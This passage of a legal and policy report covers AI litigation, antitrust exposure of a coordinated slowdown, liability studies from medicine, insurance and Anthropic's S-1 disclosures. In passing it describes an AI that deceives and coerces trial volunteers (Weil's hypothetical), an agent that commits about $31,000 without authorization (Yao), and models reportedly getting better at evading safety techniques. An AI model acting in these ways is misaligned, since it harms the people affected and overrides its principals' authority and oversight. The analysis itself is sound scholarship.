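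Still, news stories would miss a former employee who decided not to talk to a watchdog, or a small group that quietly abandoned a report. Calvin himself waited to give his full account until the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. The costs are reasonably well documented, but the chilling effect on speech, though plausible, is mostly asserted.

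### The suit over an AI slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and strengthening safety measures. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, responded favorably. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

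The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers argue that if the leading developers agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. They seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

The subscribers rely on public statements and have no leaked emails. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written in an essay that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic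 and Google DeepMind had begun joint work several weeks earlier. The subscribers treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

Using the essay this way penalizes executives for candor, because one who publicly asks whether a safety agreement is legal gives plaintiffs something to quote.

The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Senior employees at several labs acknowledged this in a July 2026 statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which the subscribers also cite as an early sign of coordination.

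Antitrust law favors plaintiffs on costs. Defendants who lose pay triple damages and the plaintiffs' legal fees, and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. Defendants who win normally still pay their own lawyers. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They would lose $600 million in a year, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion in damages if they lost the suit.

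The subscribers are a long way from collecting that. They sued less than a week after the essay, when it would have been very hard to show that any chatbot was worse than it would otherwise have been. They also need facts that suggest an agreement. A company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to delay a model, and several weeks of joint work might have involved only sharing test results. Lehane's statement is their best evidence, because it describes something the companies did. The court had apparently not ruled on any of this by early December 2026.

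### Lobbying is protected, but private agreements are not

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine takes its name from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. In the first, railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly asking the government to act, even if they want a law that would harm their rivals. The main exception is for shams, such as a baseless petition that a company files only to burden a competitor with the process.

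The doctrine should protect Amodei's request for a waiver and the July statement, which called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers concede much of this, since they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

Antitrust law would still apply to a private agreement among AI companies to delay their models until Congress acted, however good the companies' reasons. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their pay. The lawyers wanted legislation, but they were restraining trade themselves to get it.

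Safety is not an easy defense to an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defense that competition itself is harmful. The companies would do better to argue that a specific joint measure, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities, improves their products. An agreement to progress more slowly is much harder to defend that way.

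### The debate over a waiver

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That goes further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. Some senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

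Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies started weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not say which expert gave which answer, so the responses are better evidence of the arguments than of how widely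 antitrust lawyers share them.

Companies have less official guidance on cooperating with competitors than they used to. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines just before leaving office, and regulators asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller nevertheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, which supports Altman's view that at least some of this work can start without an exemption.

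Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters would be useful, but they do not stop customers from suing, so the four subscribers could have brought the same case even if the companies had such a letter. Only Congress can reliably block private suits, and most of the experts did not want it to write an exemption.

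That gives the companies an incentive to talk to each other less. Their lawyers can easily reduce the risk by telling executives not to discuss the pace of development with competitors, and might also cut back harmless exchanges about safety tests. There is no public evidence that *Buist* has had this effect. Amodei's request shows that antitrust law was a concern before anyone sued, but OpenAI went ahead despite it.

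The suit therefore discourages private agreements to slow down, but not caution in general. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation that sets requirements in advance. If the government required every developer to pass the same safety tests before releasing a model, the companies could all slow down without agreeing among themselves.

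## Whether liability produces safety: studies of AI litigation, medicine and medical devices

Most AI suits that make the news are unusual, so they are a poor guide to ordinary AI litigation. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, classifying 559 opinions that US federal judges wrote between 2006 and April 2026. Its counts indicate what people sue over, but not whether suing makes anyone safer. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where economists have compared patients who can sue with patients who cannot.

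### What federal judges write about

Yu and colleagues searched a government archive for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team developed its categories on small batches of opinions, then had GPT-5 classify the rest. Researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand, and agreement on the topic was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

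| Topic | Opinions | Share, leaving out AI in the legal process |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the legal process | 217 | |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 6% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 5% |

The 217 opinions in the top row mostly concern people who filed AI-written documents, which suggests that AI is changing what it costs to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of a passenger with a $50 claim over a cancelled flight, who would have to pay a lawyer $500 to pursue it. If an AI tool prepares the claim for $10, the passenger can afford to file it and has less reason to accept a low offer. But courts have penalized people for citing cases a chatbot invented, so a user who doesn't know about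 that risk could lose far more than $50.

Corporations were the defendants in 265 of the other 342 opinions. Hardly any of the opinions involve physical injury. Only 38 concern harmful conduct, a category broad enough to include a company's use of an AI service without paying for it. Only 15 of those 38 involve someone affected by an AI system suing the company that owned it.

Yu and colleagues compared these topics with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Failures and safety limitations of AI systems make up 26 percent of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for 15 percent of incidents, more than double their share of the disputes in the table. Intellectual property, the largest subject of those disputes, has almost no equivalent in the database. The comparison is rough because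 the database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are unlikely to describe training on a novel as an incident, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences in labeling alone.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that people sue over what existing law recognizes. Someone harmed by a finished product may sue over how the company collected data or advertised, because the law on those subjects is clearer or provides fixed damages. Many discrimination claims require proof of intent, which is very hard to find in an opaque algorithm. Even an alarming near miss usually gives nobody a legal claim.

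### What the opinions leave out

If litigation mainly affects companies that want to avoid it, a count of judicial opinions will miss most of its effect. No judge writes an opinion when a company pays after receiving a demand letter, or cancels a risky feature because its lawyers objected. Anthropic switched from pirated to purchased books before any author had sued it, and the public learned of this only because a later case reached a ruling.

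The sample also leaves out state courts, which are handling the coordinated ChatGPT death cases and Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. It counts opinions rather than disputes, so a case that lasts for years can add many opinions to the sample, while one that settles in a month may add none. The sample probably overrepresents parties that can afford to keep litigating. That may be one reason why 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions involved one owner of an AI system suing another.

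### Patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System provides something close to an experiment on liability. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them on a base, but they can if they go to a civilian hospital under contract with the military. Military retirees and the dependents of active-duty personnel can sue in either place.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this arrangement to measure defensive medicine, the extra care doctors provide for fear of a lawsuit. For example, if an active-duty patient costs $9,000 to treat on base and $10,000 off base, while a similar dependent costs $9,500 and $10,000, base hospitals save $1,000 on the active-duty patient and $500 on the dependent. Immunity cannot explain the $500 saved on the dependent, who can sue in either place, but it probably explains the additional $500 saved on the active-duty patient. Frakes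 and Gruber also studied the closing of some base hospitals, which pushed active-duty patients into civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue.

Both methods produced similar estimates, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper. Using records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5 percent. Patients who could not sue received 22 percent less diagnostic testing. The study found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to the hospital.

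This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that liability improves safety. Doctors responded to the threat of a suit, but mainly by ordering tests that seem to have done their patients little good. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive, and the military setting is unusual. Active-duty patients are healthier than most, so extra tests are less likely to find a problem. Military doctors are also more likely than others to earn a salary, and doctors who are paid for each test might respond differently.

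*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) reached a more favorable conclusion about liability. Five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, which made malpractice suits less valuable. An earlier version of the study compared hospitals there with hospitals in 26 states that introduced no caps in those years. Preventable injuries to patients rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps, according to a 2015 review by Nora Freeman Engstrom for Jotwell. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with hospitals slowly putting less effort into preventing mistakes.

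Engstrom gives good reasons for caution. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, and an individual doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on past claims, so it is surprising that caps would have such a large effect. The injury figures come from billing records, which miss many mistakes, and something else may have changed in the five states. Other research is mixed. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*, a review article, quotes the finding that a higher risk of liability is not significantly associated with better care.

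The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. Zabinski and Black also found no noticeable rise in deaths, and they think most of the additional mistakes were not serious enough to kill anyone. Frakes and Gruber focused on deaths and readmissions, measures that would miss many of those mistakes. So liability could plausibly lead doctors to order wasteful tests and also lead hospitals to prevent some infections and surgical errors.

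### Suits against the makers of medical devices

Product liability is a closer comparison for AI than malpractice is, because it concerns a company's design rather than one doctor's decision. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of suits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of that type. The drop was about half as large for competitors selling the same type of device. The sued companies did not slow down in other product areas, and their applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, which took about seven years on average.

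A bad product could cause both the suits and the slowdown, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in litigation unrelated to quality. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database closed to the public. Lawsuits rose with the number of public reports but not with the number of hidden ones. Two products with similar problems could therefore face different amounts of litigation, and the slowdown also appeared when Galasso and Luo compared such products.

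The devices that companies introduced during the litigation seem to have been safer than earlier ones. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death, and the share fell further for devices introduced after the suits ended. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk of injury. Doctors might also have stopped using a type of device on their sickest patients once the lawsuits began. The patent data do not have these problems, and they show that companies filed more safety-related patents during the suits, which also suggests more work on safety.

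A lawsuit can discourage quick improvements to a product. Lawyers often advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Such advice doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Public pressure may have mattered more than the risk of helping the plaintiffs.

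### When victims sue the supplier

In an earlier study of medical implants, liability had a much worse effect. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products unrelated to either scandal, such as heart valves.

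Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products directly involved in the lawsuits. Patenting of other implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. The decline was larger for US companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. Patients probably lost a lot, since Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year. DuPont's own innovation didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

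In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered over the following years, though Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not as proof that the exemption worked.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Suppose, for example, that an AI developer earns $200,000 a year by selling access to its model to small mental health startups, and faces a 1 percent chance each year of owing $50 million for something one of them does. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the developer would do better to refuse them all, including those whose products help people.

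The analogy supports protecting some suppliers more than others. DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw joint, but a model developer can train its model to respond better to someone in distress. Making the developer pay for harm may therefore lead to a safer product. A company that only rents out computing power is much more like DuPont.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

A developer worried about defamation might block too many answers, which would be the AI version of defensive medicine. Economists can estimate the cost of unnecessary medical tests because the tests appear on bills. A refusal costs the developer almost nothing, and nobody records what happened to the person who needed an answer. A study of AI companies could therefore find that liability had reduced harmful answers but miss the harm caused by the refusals it had encouraged.

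Another difference is that the FDA already regulated device makers, which had to apply before selling a new device and report problems afterward. The device studies measure what lawsuits add to that system, and they may overstate what lawsuits could do for a technology that mostly lacks such a system.

The hidden FDA database is relevant to California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but exempts those reports from public records requests. The exemption makes companies more willing to be candid with officials. But if AI works like medical devices, it also means the reports will lead to few lawsuits, so legislators have to decide whether they want candor or lawsuits more.

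Regulation can also replace lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that suits over such devices declined after the ruling. A federal system for approving AI models could have the same effect if Congress wrote it to block state claims, and developers would have good reason to ask for that.

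The biggest difference between medical devices and AI models may be timing. A device can stay on sale for decades, while OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT within about two years of its release. A seven-year lawsuit would end several model generations after the one that led to it. But if a suit leads an AI company to make a change, people benefit much sooner, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight for every user, whereas replacing an implant requires surgery.

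Delay also has different effects for medical devices and AI. Patients die when a good heart valve is approved more slowly. Releasing a powerful AI model more slowly also delays its benefits, but it may give the developer more time to find dangerous flaws. Some people would see a 40 percent slowdown as a serious harm, and others would see it as a benefit, including the executives who have called for a slowdown.

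### The case for using tort law on catastrophic risks

The law professor Gabriel Weil made one of the most ambitious arguments for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil starts from the fact that no developer could pay the full damages from the worst AI disasters, and that in the most extreme case no courts would be left to award them.

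Weil proposes charging developers for those risks in smaller cases. If an AI system causes a harm that a court can handle, and the incident reveals a risk of much worse harm, the developer would pay punitive damages based on the larger risk. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some are hurt. The same tendency in a more capable system could be catastrophic.

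Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $1 million. The model also has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident with $10 million in damages. Under ordinary rules, the smaller accident adds $100,000 to the developer's expected liability, so the developer would not pay $50 million for a precaution that removed both dangers. If a court added about $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise to about $100 million, and it would pay for the precaution.

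Present law makes such an award very unlikely. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages. Weil would drop that requirement, and a legislature could do so, but it could not change the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one would be 1,000 times the compensation.

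Setting the size of the award is another problem. The right award would be about $1 billion if the chance of disaster were 1 in a million and about $100 billion if it were 1 in 10,000, and no jury could tell which of these chances was correct. Weil's defenders can reply that a regulator deciding how much testing to require faces the same uncertainty, and that the law now charges developers almost nothing for this risk, which is certainly the wrong amount. That is a good reply to the claim that the estimate must be exact, but an error by a factor of ten could bankrupt a careful company. A regulator that required too many tests would do less damage and could correct its mistake.

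A developer could also respond by preventing the small accident but not the large one. For example, it might stop its model from deceiving trial volunteers without making the model more honest in general. Or the developer might hide the accident, because admitting it could cost $10 billion.

### Negligence, proof and contracts

Other proposals rely on ordinary negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in a 2024 article for Lawfare that tort law could encourage frontier developers to take precautions such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but that regulation would also be needed. The usual objection is that courts judge a company by what its competitors do, as the judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* did, so no developer looks negligent if all of them are careless.

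Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried them. A judge could similarly hold an AI developer liable for skipping a cheap safety test that no AI company runs. Developers' published safety frameworks might also help plaintiffs, since a company that ignored its own stated precautions would have trouble calling them unreasonable. But that risk may lead companies' lawyers to advise them to promise less.

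A negligence plaintiff also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and AI agents make this harder. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed, without his authorization, to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. The agent's developer could not have predicted that particular mistake.

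Some scholars answer that a developer can foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, even if it cannot foresee how. Yao accepts that this may be enough to establish a duty of care, but not to divide the blame between the user and the developer. He proposes that courts use the agent's log, which records what the user asked for and what the agent did at each step, to find where it departed from its instructions. That would make proof much cheaper, because a judge can read a log without understanding how a neural network works. The proposal depends on developers keeping good logs, which they may be tempted not to do because *Bartz* showed that records help plaintiffs. A legal requirement to keep logs would remove that temptation. California has also passed AB 316, which prevents a defendant from escaping liability just because an AI system acted autonomously.

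Contracts create a different obstacle. Amir and colleagues note that many providers of AI legal services disclaim liability in their terms and describe their advice as "legal information". Customers often use these services because they cannot afford a lawyer, so they can hardly hire one to challenge the terms. Many providers are also young companies with few assets, which may not be enough to compensate users if one systematic error harms thousands of them.

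This objection is strongest when a single user has lost a modest amount, such as a tenant who lost a $3,000 deposit because of bad AI advice. Other plaintiffs face fewer obstacles. A waiver doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as the heirs of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. Arbitration clauses don't bind state attorneys general, and families can share the cost of discovery, as they are doing in San Francisco.

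### How insurers turn lawsuits into rules

A private insurance contract can work like a safety regulation, because an insurer that has to pay for a company's lawsuits wants fewer of them. Suppose an insurer charges a chatbot company $12 million a year but offers to lower the premium to $7 million if trained staff review conversations that show signs of danger. If the review costs $3 million, the company saves $2 million by agreeing. The insurer can also make the review a condition of coverage, so that it owes nothing if the company stops.

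Amir and colleagues want insurers to do this for AI legal services by tying premiums to measured performance and paying injured users fixed amounts without a trial. Experience with malpractice insurance suggests this may not happen. If premiums do not depend on a doctor's record, insurance weakens deterrence by protecting careless doctors from the cost of their mistakes. To do better with AI, insurers would need to know which practices reduce claims, and they have little history to learn from.

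Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would have applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

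Insurance exclusions are crude because they treat a tested AI product the same way as an untested one. A clinic that cannot insure an AI tool may decide not to use it, however safe it is. A customer with more bargaining power may demand that the developer promise to cover any claims, which moves the risk to the company best able to reduce it. If an exclusion leaves a small business uninsured, someone it injures may be unable to collect compensation.

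A few insurers do set their prices according to an AI system's quality. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy in 2025 that pays when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, has AI agents tested against its own safety standard and bases coverage on the results. These products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI tools. They give those businesses a reason to test for ordinary errors but do little about the most dangerous risks that frontier developers create.

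Insurers worry most about many claims at once. They can cover one company's expensive mistake, but thousands of businesses may use the same model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock offering that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A law requiring developers to insure fully against catastrophe, which Weil's approach would favor, might therefore be impossible to obey without some government backing.

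### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic can pay large damages without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, enough for 87 settlements the size of the one in *Bartz*. Even the maximum damages of $72 billion that threatened to destroy the company in 2025 would leave it with $59 billion. Anthropic therefore now faces the threat of paying for nearly all the harm that ordinary lawsuits could involve, but a disaster would cause more harm than it could pay for. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, and at that rate $131 billion would cover about 10,000 deaths.

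Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its discussion of risks takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count, and includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings inform investors, but they also help protect the company from lawsuits. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus misleads them, and the more risks a company lists, the harder it is for them to claim later that they were misled. Investors or shareholders were the plaintiffs in 23 of the opinions that Yu and colleagues studied, and about 14 of those involved alleged securities fraud or misleading claims about what an AI product could do.

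For the public, a warning of this kind is close to an exposure-only change, because it lowers Anthropic's legal risk without making Claude any safer. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote very little about the risks to everyone except investors and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. However, securities law discourages the company from exaggerating its safety. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, which it would be unlikely to publicize by choice.

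The same pressure leads to more candid statements about copyright. In July 2026 Anthropic stressed that Judge Alsup had found training on books to be fair use. Three months later it told investors that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Both statements are defensible, because Alsup's ruling stands but binds no other judge. The second is more useful, and a shareholder could sue over it if it were false.

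Investors also reward companies for ending litigation. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought Anthropic faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright than OpenAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. One of them called unresolved copyright suits a central risk for AI companies selling stock, even if the claims might fail, because investors want to know the most they could lose. A developer preparing to go public therefore has an extra reason to settle. This strengthens the bargaining position of plaintiffs who can threaten a very large award, but it helps people with small claims much less, because investors would be unlikely to notice those claims.

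Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct along with those of stockholders. This gives the directors some legal protection if they spend money on safety that a stockholder would rather keep. But under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by Claude would have to bring an ordinary legal claim instead.
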